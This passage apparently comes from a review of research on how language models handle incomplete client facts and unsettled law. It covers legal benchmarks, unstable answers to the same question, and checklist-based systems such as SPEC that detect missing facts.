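Claude's questions closed about 40% of the gap between the incomplete and complete accounts. The researchers also constructed dialogues in which the questions either did or didn't recover the missing facts. Claude scored 0.56 after useful questions but only 0.39 after irrelevant ones, lower than its score without any questions. Habitually asking questions could therefore make legal predictions worse if the model can't identify which facts matter. The models had the most trouble with questions about amounts of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered.

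Clients can also fill a gap with something untrue. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients whose beliefs differed from what the court later found. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, picked up 84% of the relevant facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up and verification questions that experts wanted, and its final memo dealt properly with 54% of the legal issues. Models often adopted the client's theory of the case instead of testing it. They also did worse with deferential or reluctant clients, who probably need the most help.

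Models scored well below 1 in the LexPilot test even when given the complete accounts. They may have misunderstood the law, or the consultations may have left out details from the judgments. Some of the cases may also have been ones that a court could reasonably have decided either way.

### When the law itself is open

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested whether models could tell when they needed another statute to answer a question about Korean law. On its better setting, GPT-5 recognised 97% of the cases in which it had everything it needed. It picked the right missing statute 76% of the time when it had none of the relevant ones, and 65% of the time when it had some. The test left out cases in which the interpretation of the law is controversial. This makes the marking more reliable, because it is hard to mark an answer when experts disagree about it, but it also removes the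 cases in which a good lawyer would say that the law is unsettled.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard legal questions from real cases. For each question, the models were given the facts and both sides' arguments and had to say who should win. They sometimes named different winners when given exactly the same question again, even on settings meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible.

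This instability could mean that the models were sensitive to how close the cases were, or it could come from accidents of computation that have nothing to do with law. If a dispute over a skateboard could go either way, a model that sides with the warden half the time is, in a sense, well calibrated, but each user sees only one answer and cannot know that the next user will get the opposite one. A model that always gives the same answer may simply have a fixed preference for one reading of "vehicle".

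In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models whether legal terms, as ordinary speakers would understand them, covered particular situations. Changing the format of the question could lead the same model to a very different conclusion, and the models' judgements agreed only weakly to moderately with people's. In the park example, a model might give one answer to "Is a skateboard a vehicle?" and another when the choices are "covered" and "not covered". A judge who consulted a model about ordinary meaning might get an answer that depended mostly on how the question was worded.

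One response is to make interpretation more consistent. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied the rules that developers write to govern how AI systems behave, which can be as ambiguous as statutes. They borrowed two methods from law, revising ambiguous rules and adding instructions for interpreting them, and both made a panel of model interpreters agree more often. This narrows the gap for future cases, much as a legislature can by adding "including skateboards" to the ban. It does little to teach a model to recognise a gap that remains, and a panel can agree on one reading of a rule that supports two.

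None of these tests gives a model credit for answering that the law is unsettled. Work by Xu and colleagues (2024), which Jung and colleagues describe, may come closest. It uses split votes at the European Court of Human Rights to test how well models recognise disagreement among judges. This rewards models for uncertainty in roughly the right cases, although judges' votes are an unreliable guide to whether the law is unsettled.

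*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a catalogue of legal errors by AI agents, classes as an error any use of vague terms such as "unconscionability" outside their accepted boundaries. This fits Solum's idea that law can rule out some results without choosing between the rest. But a test that penalises only the excluded results would not penalise a model for presenting one of the permitted results as the only one.

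*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a standard closer to what an adviser should do. Under this standard, a good answer gives only the part that the available authority supports, states the condition under which it applies, and asks for missing facts where necessary. For example, a model could tell a skateboarder that the ban probably applies if the local court reads "vehicle" by reference to danger, and probably doesn't if the court looks for a motor. To mark that reply, experts would have to agree that both readings are available, which is easier than agreeing on which is right. The evidence for the proposal so far is a pilot with six prompts.

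### Does a checklist turn law into arithmetic?

Afane and colleagues compare SPEC with the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which encoded statutes as decision trees. These programs stopped when they reached a branch that needed an unknown fact. The approach failed to spread because experts had to translate every provision by hand and many provisions are too vague for a tree. SPEC has the model do the translation by listing the requirements in the official guidance. Finding a gap is then largely a matter of comparing two lists, which is similar to adding up a stroke-risk score with some items left blank.

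The test favours SPEC because the researchers created gaps by withholding facts that the guidance calls for, and SPEC builds its checklist from the same guidance. It may not do as well where an agency has no such manual, or where the manual omits the important fact. The researchers also acknowledge that in real cases, people may disagree about whether a fact is legally relevant.

Still, the list can't be the whole explanation. When Afane and colleagues merged the checking and reviewing steps, SPEC's success on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70%, even though a separate copy still wrote the checklist. The system also has to determine which blank entries matter, because under the guidance some considerations don't apply to every case. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method for ordinary questions that needs no official list. The model generates several suggestions of what might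 be missing, selects the most common one, and searches the text to check that it is absent. This guards against invented gaps but doesn't establish that the missing fact is needed.

Checklists can also help the person asking. *I Don't Know What to Say* (2026) describes a system that turns legal provisions into short questionnaires for people without legal training. The questionnaires made their queries more complete. Whoever writes the questions, rather than the client, then has to know which facts are legally relevant.

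Only part of the meaning of "unreasonable" can go on a checklist. The Colorado guidance contains one fairly firm rule, that losing overtime pay isn't unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed it. Otherwise it lists factors to consider without giving their weights. Those factors still break a vague question into several factual ones, so a checklist can show that nobody has asked whether the whole workforce took the cut.

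Suppose the agency then telephones the employer and fills in every entry. It learns that the worker objected in writing, that everyone in the same job took the same cut and most of them stayed, and that the firm had just lost its largest customer. The new wage was still 22% below the bottom of the local range. Two experienced adjudicators with all these facts could disagree about whether the cut was unreasonable. SPEC would have no gap left to report, so it would issue a decision that looked like its decisions in clear cases. It would be more useful to tell the adjudicator that the facts are complete and that the claim now depends on how much weight the employer's losses deserve.
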